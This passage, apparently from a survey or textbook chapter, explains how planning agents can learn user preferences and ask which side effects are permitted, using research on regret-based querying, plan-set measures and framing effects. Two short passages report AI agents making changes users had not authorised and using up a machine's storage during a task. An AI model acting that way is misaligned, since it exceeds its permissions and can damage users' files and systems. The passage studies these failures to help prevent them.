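Here n is the number of plans. The result is 1 if two attributes rank the plans identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Merging two attributes that agree would rarely eliminate a plan, so the agent learns little by asking about them. With only two attributes, time and cost, there is only one pair to ask about, and it ranks the plans in opposite orders because every faster plan costs more once the dominated plans are removed.

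Ha and Haddawy tested this rule of thumb on 500 simulated problems with random scores. The first question it chose eliminated, on average, 89% as many plans as the best possible question, compared with 65% for a question chosen at random. But merging the two attributes may eliminate few plans if one of them turns out to matter very little.

They also applied the system to treating blood clots in deep veins, with 1,022 possible plans. The attributes were death, a clot reaching the lungs, bleeding and cost. Removing dominated plans left 91. The system then asked how bleeding compared with lung clots, and the answer that bleeding mattered half as much reduced the list to 25. Bringing in the risk of death left four, and the system never asked anyone to weigh cost against death.

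However, the questions were hard. To find the weight for bleeding, the system asked users to compare a certain outcome with a gamble. In the certain outcome, the patient dies after a lung clot and $50,000 of treatment but doesn't bleed. The gamble leads to either a perfect outcome or the worst one, and users had to say what chance of the perfect outcome would make the two options equally good. Few people could answer that with confidence. Ha and Haddawy accept that some trade-offs make people uncomfortable and say that in those cases the system's choice of question should serve only as a hint.

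Sometimes no trade-off is necessary. If every flight costs between $500 and $510, the agent can show the user that range and ask whether the difference matters. *Preference Programming*, a review of methods that work with incomplete preferences, finds that these methods can outperform a conventional analysis when asking people about their preferences takes a lot of effort.

### Showing a set of plans

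Instead of learning the trade-off, the agent can also offer the user a short list of plans. Nguyen and colleagues developed a way to build this list when the user cares about time and cost but the agent doesn't know how much weight the user gives each. They score a plan p with the weighted sum from the first section, V(p, w) = w × time + (1 − w) × cost, where lower is better.

The planner has a probability distribution h(w) for the weight. It judges a set of plans P by the Integrated Convex Preference measure, or ICP:

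ICP(P) = ∫ h(w) × (lowest V(p, w) among the plans in P) dw, for w from 0 to 1

This is the average value the user gets by picking the best plan on the list. A list that covers different users scores better, because a plan that is best only for impatient people still lowers the average.

In the seven-plan example from the first section, two well-chosen plans provide nearly all the benefit of a longer list. If every weight is equally likely, offering only the slow, cheap plan at (12, 5) gives an ICP of 8.5. Adding the fast, expensive plan at (4, 25) reduces it to about 7.36, and adding a third plan at (7, 15) reduces it only to 7.32. A short list is convenient because people struggle to inspect long ones.

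Nguyen and colleagues suggest treating all weights as equally likely when nothing is known about the user, but what this assumes about the user depends on the unit of time. On the laptop, it implies an 86% chance that Dan values an hour at less than $6 and should get compression if time is measured in hours, but only a 9% chance if it is measured in minutes. A designer who wants a neutral starting point would do better to choose a plausible range for the value of time directly.

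The researchers compared three ways of finding a good list:

- Sampling draws several weights at random and finds a good plan for each. It can return the same plan repeatedly, because one plan may be best over a wide range. In the seven-plan example, every weight below about 0.67 leads to the plan at (12, 5).
- ICP-sequential adds one plan at a time, looking for whichever most improves the list. Its weakness is that a poor first plan can lead it to a poor list.
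- Hybrid finds a few plans by sampling, then improves the list with the sequential method.

In the tests, each method had ten minutes per problem to find up to ten plans. The 60 problems came from three planning-competition domains, ZenoTravel, DriverLog and Depots, with 20 from each. When all weights were equally likely, Sampling produced a better list than an ordinary planner in 59 problems, and a better list than a planner told to find plans with different actions in 56. Varying the actions alone was therefore much less useful than knowing which attributes the user cares about.

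Hybrid beat ICP-sequential in almost every problem. It beat Sampling in 37 of the 60, tied in 6 and lost in 17. Many of the losses came on large problems, where finding the first three plans used up most of the ten minutes. In DriverLog, Hybrid also lost its advantage when the planner started with a fairly good estimate of the weight. No users took part in these tests, and the ICP measure assumes that people always pick the best plan on the list.

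### Which plans to offer

A user's choice from a short list of plans also reveals something about their preferences. In *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) studied a robot that can ask only one multiple-choice question before it acts. They show that the robot loses nothing by offering only complete policies that it could carry out. If it asked any other question, it would follow some policy after each possible answer, so it can offer those policies instead and let the person choose.

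Suppose Dan's value of time is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $20 an hour. The agent could ask whether he would pay $50 to save five hours, then use the cloud if he says yes and compression if he says no. If he answers correctly, his average loss is $37.50. If the agent instead offers him the two plans, his average loss is $35.50. Offering the plans is more useful because it splits the range at $6, where the best plan changes, instead of in half at $10. Dan then gets the cloud, which is better for him, if he values an hour at between $6 and $10.

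Zhang and colleagues maximise the average value of the user's favourite among the policies offered. This average is the ICP measure with the sign reversed, so the list that would serve the user best is also the best single question to ask. They build the list by starting with the policy that looks best given current beliefs, then repeatedly adding the policy that improves the list most. For a list of two policies, this method achieves at least 75% of the best possible average value.

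Complete policies can be too complicated for people to compare, so the robot may have to show short sequences of actions instead. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the robot picks the sequences for which the person's choice would best predict which complete policy they would have chosen. In simulations of a robot collecting rocks, their method beat two established ones when the person chose between two options, but the advantage shrank as the number of options grew.

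A driving example shows why the established methods did worse. The robot has yet to learn whether its operator wants to avoid other cars or hit them, and which lane the operator prefers. One method asks the operator to compare driving on the far left with driving on the far right, because those paths differ most. Learning whether the operator wants to hit other cars would be far more useful.

These results apply when the agent can ask only one question and people answer without error. If it can ask many questions, Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing each one to rule out about half the remaining possibilities. Zilberstein and colleagues ask about hypothetical outcomes that no current policy could achieve, because the available policies may change while people's values still apply. An agent that will plan for Dan every week has a similar reason to learn his value of time, not just which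 of today's plans he prefers.

Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick add in *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* that methods aimed at an accurate model of the user's preferences can generate many questions, so an agent must also weigh how much its questions annoy the user.

### When the answers mislead

The logistic formula assumes that users' mistakes are random and will therefore average out over more questions. But some mistakes are in the same direction every time, and repeating the question then makes the agent more confident in the wrong estimate.

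The order of the options can affect which one a user chooses. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

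Suppose Dan values an hour at $12 but tends to pick whichever plan is listed last. If the agent lists compression last twice and he picks it both times, the formula gives a 99.6% probability that his value of time is $4. The usual remedy is to randomize the order and repeat some comparisons with the options swapped. If swapping the options changes Dan's answer, the agent should disregard both answers.

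Framing is a change in wording that leaves the facts the same. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a 10% risk of death during or soon after the operation. 18% chose radiation when the researchers described the results as the number of people who would live, and 44% did when they described the same results as the number who would die. The wording affected doctors as much as patients.

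An agent could influence Dan's choice just as easily by describing the cloud as "five hours faster" or as "$30 more expensive". The standard precaution is to describe every plan by the same attributes, in the same units. For important choices, the agent can describe the same outcome in two ways, such as by how many people live and by how many die, and check whether the user's answer stays the same.

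Preference reversals are harder to fix, because people can give conflicting answers to two reasonable questions. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small prize, such as a 99% chance of $4, and the other offered a lower chance of a larger prize, such as a 33% chance of $16. Participants chose between the bets and later put a price on each. Of the 173 participants, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

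The same thing happens when people weigh harm against money. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) describes two road-safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the first, which implies that they valued preventing a casualty at $614,000 or more. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Nearly all their answers implied a preference for the cheaper programme.

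This weakens the case for comparisons, because it isn't clear which method reveals what people really want. Analysts usually ask the question both ways, show people any conflict between their answers and let them decide which to change. If the conflict remains, the agent can keep both figures as the ends of a range. For Dan, the conflict would matter only if one figure was below $6 an hour and the other above.

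Questions that split the range well can also be the hardest to answer, because the two plans are close to equally good for many users. Researchers have begun to measure this difficulty. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for learning preferences from comparisons of robot paths, participants rated how easy it was to choose and how much effort the task took. If Dan finds compression and the cloud nearly equal, choosing the wrong one matters little to him today, but the mistake could matter more later if the agent applies what it learned to a higher-stakes decision.

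Even consistent answers show only which plan a person prefers when they see it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) had users compare pairs of plans for solving problems and then carry them out, and found that people do not reliably prefer the plans that help them. Comparing the plans first made no clear difference to how accurately or quickly people solved the problems. Dan might choose compression because it is free, then find that his laptop is too slow to use for the next six hours.

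## Asking which side effects are acceptable

Every plan uses time and money, so a few comparisons can tell an agent how to trade one for the other. Side effects are far more numerous. A plan for tidying a laptop could change hundreds of files, folders and settings, and no user would answer a question about each. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows which of these questions an agent can skip and which it should ask first. The user only has to say whether a change is acceptable, not how bad it would be.

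### Free, locked and unknown features

In this method, a feature is anything in the agent's surroundings that its actions could change, such as whether a door is open or a file exists. The agent sorts features into three groups: free features, which it may change in any way; locked features, which it must never change; and unknown features, which nobody has told it how to classify. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

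Weld and Etzioni's agent may change anything the user has not protected with a dont-disturb condition, whereas this agent may change only what the user has released. If the user forgets to mention a feature, this agent is likely to produce a slower plan rather than lose a file.

Current language-model agents don't always follow this rule. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4% on a set of tasks that were hard for other reasons.

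### Features that never need a question

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. The other routes go through door d1, which is open, and door d2, which is closed. On the way to d2, the robot can push aside box b1 or box b2, or take longer by going round all the boxes. The building also has a third box, b3, and a third door, d3. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, open closed doors or move boxes, which might contain something fragile.

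| Route, quickest first | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | carpet |
| Move b1 and open d2 | b1, d2 |
| Move b2 and open d2 | b2, d2 |
| Walk round the boxes and open d2 | d2 |

Each of these routes is the best one under some set of answers from the user. Zhang and colleagues call such plans "dominating policies" and the features they change "relevant". Box b3 and door d3 are irrelevant because no set of answers would make the best route move that box or open that door, so the robot never asks about either.

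To find the dominating policies, the robot first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, which gives the carpet route. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which gives the route past b1. Each new plan can add features to the list of relevant ones. The robot keeps locking combinations of features from this list, smallest first, until the list stops growing and it has tried them all.

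The four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot only has to plan for five of them. With the carpet locked, for example, the best plan moves b1 and opens d2. That plan never touches b2, so locking b2 as well doesn't change it. Once the robot finds no route with the carpet and d2 locked, it can skip every larger combination that includes both. Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot still finds every dominating policy when it takes these shortcuts.

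Suppose the laptop agent knows that it may compress files, but not whether it may lose files that have no copy, let an outside company hold files, or open the laptop's case. If all three are allowed, the best plan is to delete files. If losing files isn't allowed, the best plan is cloud storage, and if outside storage isn't allowed either, it is compression. Fitting a new drive, which requires opening the case, is never the best plan, so the agent doesn't have to ask about the case.

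The method works best when few features are relevant, because each additional one can double the number of combinations. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, ran the 2018 algorithm on small grid worlds with every feature unknown. It solved none within 30 minutes, because it spent most of that time computing dominating policies.

### One question about k features

Suppose the agent already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. The user says whether each of them is free. Let c be the set of unknown features that the user would in fact allow the agent to change, and let u(q, c) be the value of the agent's best safe plan after it has asked question q. Then:

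maximum regret of q = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here q′ is any other question about k features. The formula gives the most the agent could lose by asking q when a different question would have led to a better plan. The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, applying the minimax rule to questions instead of plans.

If the laptop agent can ask about only one feature, it has two candidates. Compression, at $60, is its safe plan.

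| Question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| May I lose the 200 files? | the user says no but would have allowed cloud storage, at $40 | $20 |
| May an outside company hold them? | the user would have allowed deletion, at $1 | $59 |

The agent therefore asks about losing the files. This is the right question for Ana, who would say yes and save $59, but the rule doesn't account for how likely users are to say yes. Suppose 10% of users would allow the loss and 60% would allow outside storage. Asking about the loss would then save $5.90 on average, and asking about storage would save $12. A designer with even a rough idea of these chances would do better to compare average savings.

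Computing the maximum regret directly would require checking every set of permissions against every pair of questions. Zhang and colleagues show that the agent needs to check only dominating policies that change at most k unknown features. In the worst case for q, the user allows changes to exactly the features that one of these policies changes, since allowing changes to any others could only help q.

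The agent doesn't have to check every possible question. It starts with any question, finds the policy responsible for that question's worst case, and adds the features that policy changes to a pool. It builds further questions only from the pool. Once the pool stops growing, the best question in it is the best overall. The agent can also skip some questions built from the pool. An earlier question's worst-case policy may change features that the question didn't cover. If a new question covers none of those features either, its maximum regret can't be smaller, so the agent can skip it.

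In one example, a robot can reach the switch by crossing any one of many carpets, and some routes are slower than others. The best question about two features covers the carpets on the two quickest routes. To find it, the search considers only the carpets on the three quickest routes.

The experiments used a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets and a carpet-free path along two edges, so that the robot always had a safe plan. Before moving, it could ask one question about k features. Over 1,500 trials, the algorithm always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and it was much faster as k grew. A greedy method, which keeps adding the features that most reduce the regret, often did as well for small k but did worse than the algorithm for larger k. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When it could ask about nearly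 all of them, even random questions did well. Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret, giving each feature a probability of being free to change. Their algorithm still did better than the greedy method unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

### Finding a first safe plan

Sometimes every plan the agent can find changes a feature that it doesn't know it may change, so it has no plan it knows is safe to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers this case. The agent asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It needs an estimate of the chance that each feature is free to change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

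In their example, one plan changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The chances that features 1, 2 and 3 are free to change are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, respectively. If neither compression nor a new drive were possible on the laptop, feature 1 could be letting files leave the laptop, feature 2 could be using one storage company, and feature 3 could be using another.

A natural approach is to pick the plan most likely to be safe and ask about its features, starting with the one most likely to be free to change. Both plans have a 0.3 chance of being safe, so the agent picks one, say the first, and asks about feature 2. It could instead start with feature 1.

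| First question | Answers | Chance | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 is locked, so neither plan is safe | 0.50 | 1 |
| | 1 and 2 are free | 0.30 | 2 |
| | 1 is free and 2 is locked, so 3 decides | 0.20 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | 2 is free, so 1 decides | 0.60 | 2 |
| | 2 and 3 are locked | 0.16 | 2 |
| | 2 is locked and 3 is free, so 1 decides | 0.24 | 3 |

Starting with feature 1 takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 questions on average. Starting with feature 2 takes 0.6 × 2 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.24 × 3 = 2.24 questions. Feature 1 is the better choice because both plans depend on it, so a single "no" can end the search.

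Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general method by treating the search as two covering problems. To prove that no safe plan exists, the agent must find a locked feature in every plan. To show that one does exist, it must find a free feature in every blocking set, meaning a smallest possible set of features that would rule out all the plans if the user locked them. Here the blocking sets are {1} and {2, 3}. The agent scores each feature by its expected progress on both problems:

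score = chance it is free × share of blocking sets containing it + chance it is locked × share of plans changing it

Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the agent asks about feature 1.

This score can lead to a poor order of questions when a safe plan is unlikely. If the chances of a yes for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, feature 1 still scores highest, at 0.55 against 0.5 for the other two, but the user will probably say yes, which leaves both plans undecided. Starting with feature 1 takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about features 2 and 3 first, to try to rule out both plans, takes 2.09. A second scoring rule accounts for the probability that any safe plan exists, about 17% here, and picks the better order.

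The researchers tested both rules on a 6 × 6 grid with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, and the second came slightly closer. With 14 carpets, computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than applying either rule. On a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, the best strategy would have taken too long to compute. There, the second rule came closest to a program that was given all the answers in advance and used only the questions needed to prove the result. Both sets of experiments replaced people with a simulated user that always answered correctly.

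### Where the assumptions fail

Both algorithms guarantee that the agent changes nothing without permission, but only for features in its model. Suppose Carla has a spreadsheet that reads figures from some of her old files, and moving those files to the cloud breaks the links. The agent treats unknown features in its model as locked, but if the model leaves out the links, the agent never asks about them.

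Something similar happens in tests of real agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes an agent that used up a machine's storage to advance its task, risking a system crash. An agent that asked permission for each file it wrote could still do this if it didn't track the remaining space. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tries to protect users from hidden effects through the file system, instead of relying on the agent to foresee them.

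Even when the feature is in the model, the user may understand it differently. The agent might ask Ben, "May I change where your old files are stored?" Ben says yes, thinking of another folder on his laptop, but in the agent's model the feature also covers an outside company's servers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user understands the features as the agent represents them. A designer can make that shared understanding more likely by having the agent describe the result, for example that an outside company would hold the files.

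Users also need more options than yes and no. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people in the United States what data an imagined assistant could share with its tools. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for this time only. When the tool was a cloud drive for work, 64.5% of the answers were yes for this time only, and 22.6% were "always". An agent that moved a feature to the free group after a single yes would often assume more permission than the user gave.

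Some users would allow a side effect only on a condition. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding revertible features, such as a door that the robot may open if it closes it before finishing. On the laptop, Ana might allow the agent to remove any file that is also on her backup drive, and to erase the backup of any file that is still on the laptop. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but an agent that acted on both for the same file would destroy it. The agent therefore needs a rule that at least one of the two copies must remain.

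Whether a user should accept a side effect can also depend on what the alternative costs. Ben should refuse the cloud when compression takes six hours. If compression took 12 hours, it would cost him $120, compared with $90 for the cloud, and he should accept. His feelings about outside servers are the same in both cases, so neither "free" nor "locked" describes them. The agent would have to tell him how much time and money each answer would take, and ask again when those amounts changed.

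People may agree to a change because they think the task requires it. Some of Wu and colleagues' questions included data that the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. Ben might allow outside storage if he assumed it was the only way to free the space, so the agent should mention that compression would also work.

The assumption that permissions are independent fails differently, because a user might allow cloud storage for photographs but forbid it for tax records. If the agent has one feature for all the old files, neither allowing nor forbidding cloud storage is right for all of them. Wu and colleagues found distinctions this fine among the participants whose answers varied most. Within finance, these participants often refused to share their social security and bank account numbers but allowed their tax filing status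 to be shared.

Splitting the feature in two solves that problem, but the answers to the new questions are likely to be related, because someone who refuses one storage company will often refuse another. In the example with three features, suppose features 2 and 3 were always both free or both locked. An agent that used this fact would need 1.5 questions on average instead of 1.7, because it would never ask about the second company after the user had refused the first.

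Wu and colleagues' program learned from a participant's earlier permission decisions and those of similar people, and predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without the participant's own history, accuracy was 66.9%. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had language models predict the privacy answers of 1,000 people from their demographics, experience and stated attitudes, and the best model got only 40.4% right. The figures aren't directly comparable, because most answers in the second test were on four- or five-point scales and the model had to match them exactly. Still, a general profile seems to be a poor substitute for a user's own decisions.

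It is much safer for an agent to use predictions like these to choose its questions than to use them instead of asking. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a crude method of choosing questions can't make the agent unsafe, because the agent still acts only on permissions the user has given. A wrong prediction leads it to ask a less useful question, but if it treated that prediction as permission, it could send someone's tax records to a company they had never approved.

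### When the user misunderstands what the agent can do

Users also leave things out because they have the wrong idea of how the agent will work. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a household robot asked to make tea. Its owner wants good tea but doesn't say so, because they expect the robot to climb a ladder and fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, so the quickest plan it can carry out satisfies the request with the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

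The owner can easily answer a question about a single fact, such as whether she would mind if the robot made the tea without water. A general question like "Are you sure that's all you need?" wouldn't help, because she never considered that the robot might use other leaves and the question gives her no reason to.

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, the user describes a plan she thinks the robot could follow. The robot works out what would be true after that plan if her beliefs were correct. In the tea example, the tea would be good and the robot would have used a ladder. Her real goal must be among these facts. If the robot can make them all true with a plan of its own, it doesn't have to ask anything. Otherwise it asks about them one at a time, starting with those it estimates to be most informative. It stops when it can achieve both everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't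 yet asked about, or when she wants something it can't achieve.

Tests of the method used 25 standard planning problems, with part of each goal deleted and errors introduced into the simulated user's model. In 13 problems, the robot didn't need to ask any questions. In the hardest problem, it asked about an average of 29 of the 55 possible facts.

Carla might be used to a program that frees space on her laptop only by compressing files. If she thinks the new agent works the same way, she has no reason to tell it to keep her files. The agent could infer that she expects all her files to stay on the laptop. If it can't compress them, it can ask whether they must be kept and whether they must stay on the laptop. She would say that they must be kept but can be stored elsewhere, and the agent could then choose cloud storage.

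It is not always possible to correct a user's instructions without changing her beliefs. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user has them the wrong way round, so any reward she would approve makes the robot press the unsafe switch. They conclude that the agent should look for the results she expects instead of a single "true" reward. Their algorithm asks questions such as "Do I need to avoid this state?", but only about states that stand in the way of a plan. On grids of up to 144 squares, it averaged between 1.4 and about 14 questions. A comparison method that asked no questions violated at least one of the user's expectations in most cases.

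Both methods assume that the agent already knows what the user wrongly believes. The method in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, needs only a set of possible beliefs. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum. She also wants to see the city centre on the way, but doesn't mention it because she thinks every route goes through it. The agent knows that the metro bypasses the centre. The method lists the places that a user might consider unavoidable, tries to plan a route through all of them, and asks the user only when it can't include them all. In simulated 8 × 8 mazes, it asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every such place. In an 8 × 8 layout with four connected rooms, it didn't reduce the number of questions.

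In an accompanying user study, 54 people compared a robot that asked one well-chosen question with a robot that asked about everything, which meant 22 questions in a tour-guide scenario and five in an office. About two thirds preferred the robot that asked less. Participants' answers matched what the best plan required only 68% of the time, although the algorithm assumes users always answer correctly.

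## Finding preferences the user has not stated

Asking the user a question helps only if they have an answer. A request can leave out a preference for three reasons, and each calls for a different approach.

The user may know the preference but not have mentioned it. Ben knows that he doesn't want an outside company to hold his files, but he didn't think to say so when he asked for more space. A direct question will reveal the preference.

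Users may recognise a preference only when they see an option. Carla has never thought about which files she needs offline, so if the agent asked whether she had any other requirements, she would say no. But if she read that the cloud plan moves her travel documents off the laptop, she would realise that she wants to keep them there.

The user may instead form the preference while choosing. Dan has never had to decide whether a slow laptop for six hours is worse than paying $30. He can give an answer, but it might have been different if the agent had presented the choice differently.

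The agent can't use the request to tell these cases apart, because none of the three users has stated a preference. To distinguish Carla from Dan, the agent would have to put the same choice to them in several ways. Carla would object to losing the documents each time, whereas Dan's answers would vary.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that people often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only a limited amount of information. People instead construct preferences when they need them, using strategies that depend on the task.

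Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of experiments that support this view. In one that he ran with Tversky and Kahneman, people considered two delayed payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each, 75% put a higher price on the later one. More than half reversed their preference. Slovic suggests that asking for a price draws attention to the dollar amounts and away from the wait. In a related experiment with bets, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were not money but items such as cinema passes and restaurant meals.

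In another experiment, people compared cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for cleaner air seem nobler, while a computer upgrade brings familiar prices to mind. An agent that weighs a user's privacy against a storage fee could also get conflicting answers, depending on whether it asks the user to choose or to name a price.

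The economists Grether and Plott listed 13 faults in the early studies that might explain these results, including weak incentives and the chance that people behaved oddly because psychologists ran the experiments. They designed their own experiment to avoid these faults, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. People may therefore develop stable preferences about choices they face often, but few users tidy their disks often enough to develop them that way.

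If a preference forms during the conversation, it is unclear what regret should mean. Suppose Ben's choices between plans imply that he values keeping his files off outside servers at $50, but he says $10 when the agent asks for a price. Cloud storage is then $30 worse for him than compression if the first figure is right, and $10 better if the second is. Nothing else about Ben determines which figure is his true preference.

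One response is that a true value exists and some questions distort it. In a diagnostic experiment, nearly two thirds of reversals occurred because people priced the riskier bet above a sum of money they preferred to the bet. Slovic cautions that this result shows only that choosing and pricing disagree, not that the choices were right and the prices wrong.

Slovic compares three views of preference to three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third. On that view, asking people about their preferences partly creates those preferences, so the asker should use a method that stands up to scrutiny. This gives an agent another reason to describe every plan by the same attributes and let the user resolve any conflicting answers.

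The constructive view also implies a risk that an agent will shape the preferences it is trying to learn. If an agent described cloud storage so favourably that Ben came to like it, his regret would be zero when measured by his new preferences, and a satisfaction survey would show no problem. Slovic recounts the philosopher MacLean's similar concern about doctors, who help construct their patients' preferences when they explain treatments. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules.

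Slovic applies this view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it doesn't mean that every preference depends on how a question is worded. Carla, for example, would probably want to keep the only copies of her photographs no matter how someone asked her.

### Showing examples and inviting objections

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) presents a method for people who don't know what they want until they see what is available. In example critiquing, a program shows a few options and the user says what is wrong with them. The program adds each objection to its model of the user's preferences and searches again. Users don't have to answer questions about preferences they haven't formed.

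Their main example is a student looking for somewhere to live.

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| 3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| 4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
| 5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| 6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

The student asks only for a low rent. She would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes away, so option 4 is best for her, but the program first shows option 1. When she objects that it is furnished, the program shows option 3. When she objects that option 3 is too far away, the program finds option 4.

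The program has to remember her objections. If it considered only her latest objection when looking for something similar to the last option, it would go from option 3 to option 7, then return to option 3 when she said option 7 was too expensive.

A direct question could have misled the program. If it had asked whether she preferred a room, a studio or an apartment, she might have said an apartment, because apartments are more often unfurnished. The program would then have favoured option 3 or 7 because of a preference she doesn't really have.

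People object only to what they see, so users who see only the best matches may leave some preferences unstated. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only three-kilogram models and never mention weight. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions, which are options that would probably become the best match if the user had one more preference. An option with an extreme value is often a poor suggestion. In one housing example, the option closest to the university is expensive and furnished, so a user could wrongly conclude that living close means giving up everything else.

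To score a suggestion, the program estimates the chance that a new preference would lift the option above all the options that currently beat it. For option 4, those are the two cheaper rooms. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the student has a hidden preference about each of the other three attributes. If she has one, the chance that it favours option 4 over both rooms is 0.5 for type, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furnishing. The score is then:

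1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

Option 3 scores 0.45, and no other option scores above 0.13.

The same idea applies to the laptop example. For a user who has asked only for something quick and cheap, deletion is the best match. Compression and cloud storage are good suggestions, because either could be best if the user also wants to keep the files. A new drive is a poor suggestion, because compression dominates it.

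Viappiani and colleagues tested suggestions on a website for student housing. One version showed the six best matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Among 63 people who used the site during one winter, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial list, compared with 0.64 for the others. Both groups went through about three rounds.

In a supervised study, 40 people searched both with and without suggestions, then read through all 100 apartments to find the one they liked best. Among those who started without suggestions, 45% had found that apartment on their first search and 80% on their second, with suggestions. The abstract's claim of an improvement of "up to 78%" is the relative increase from 45% to 80%, some of which could come from practice. Among those who started with suggestions, 72% found their favourite on the first search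 and 67% on the second, without them. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, 45% without suggestions and 72% with them, with about 20 people in each group.

When shown suggestions, people also chose more expensive apartments, at an average of 570 francs a month compared with 532 without them. The researchers interpret this as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more for what suits them better. But if people form preferences as they look, seeing attractive extras may also have made them willing to spend more, and the study can't separate these explanations.

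Viappiani and colleagues recommend their method for unfamiliar choices that involve low to medium spending. They expect systematic questioning to work better for very important decisions, where people understand their preferences well.

### Questions written by a language model

Language models can ask users about preferences that designers didn't list in advance. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the person to judge.

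The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered the model's questions, while others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or, for articles, labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases.

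The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the difference on the moral questions could have been chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

One participant confidently wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A user who asks an agent to "delete anything older than two years" could likewise abandon that rule on seeing the list of files.

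Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and found no difference. This is some evidence that the model didn't push everyone in one direction. But they compared group averages, so they would have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

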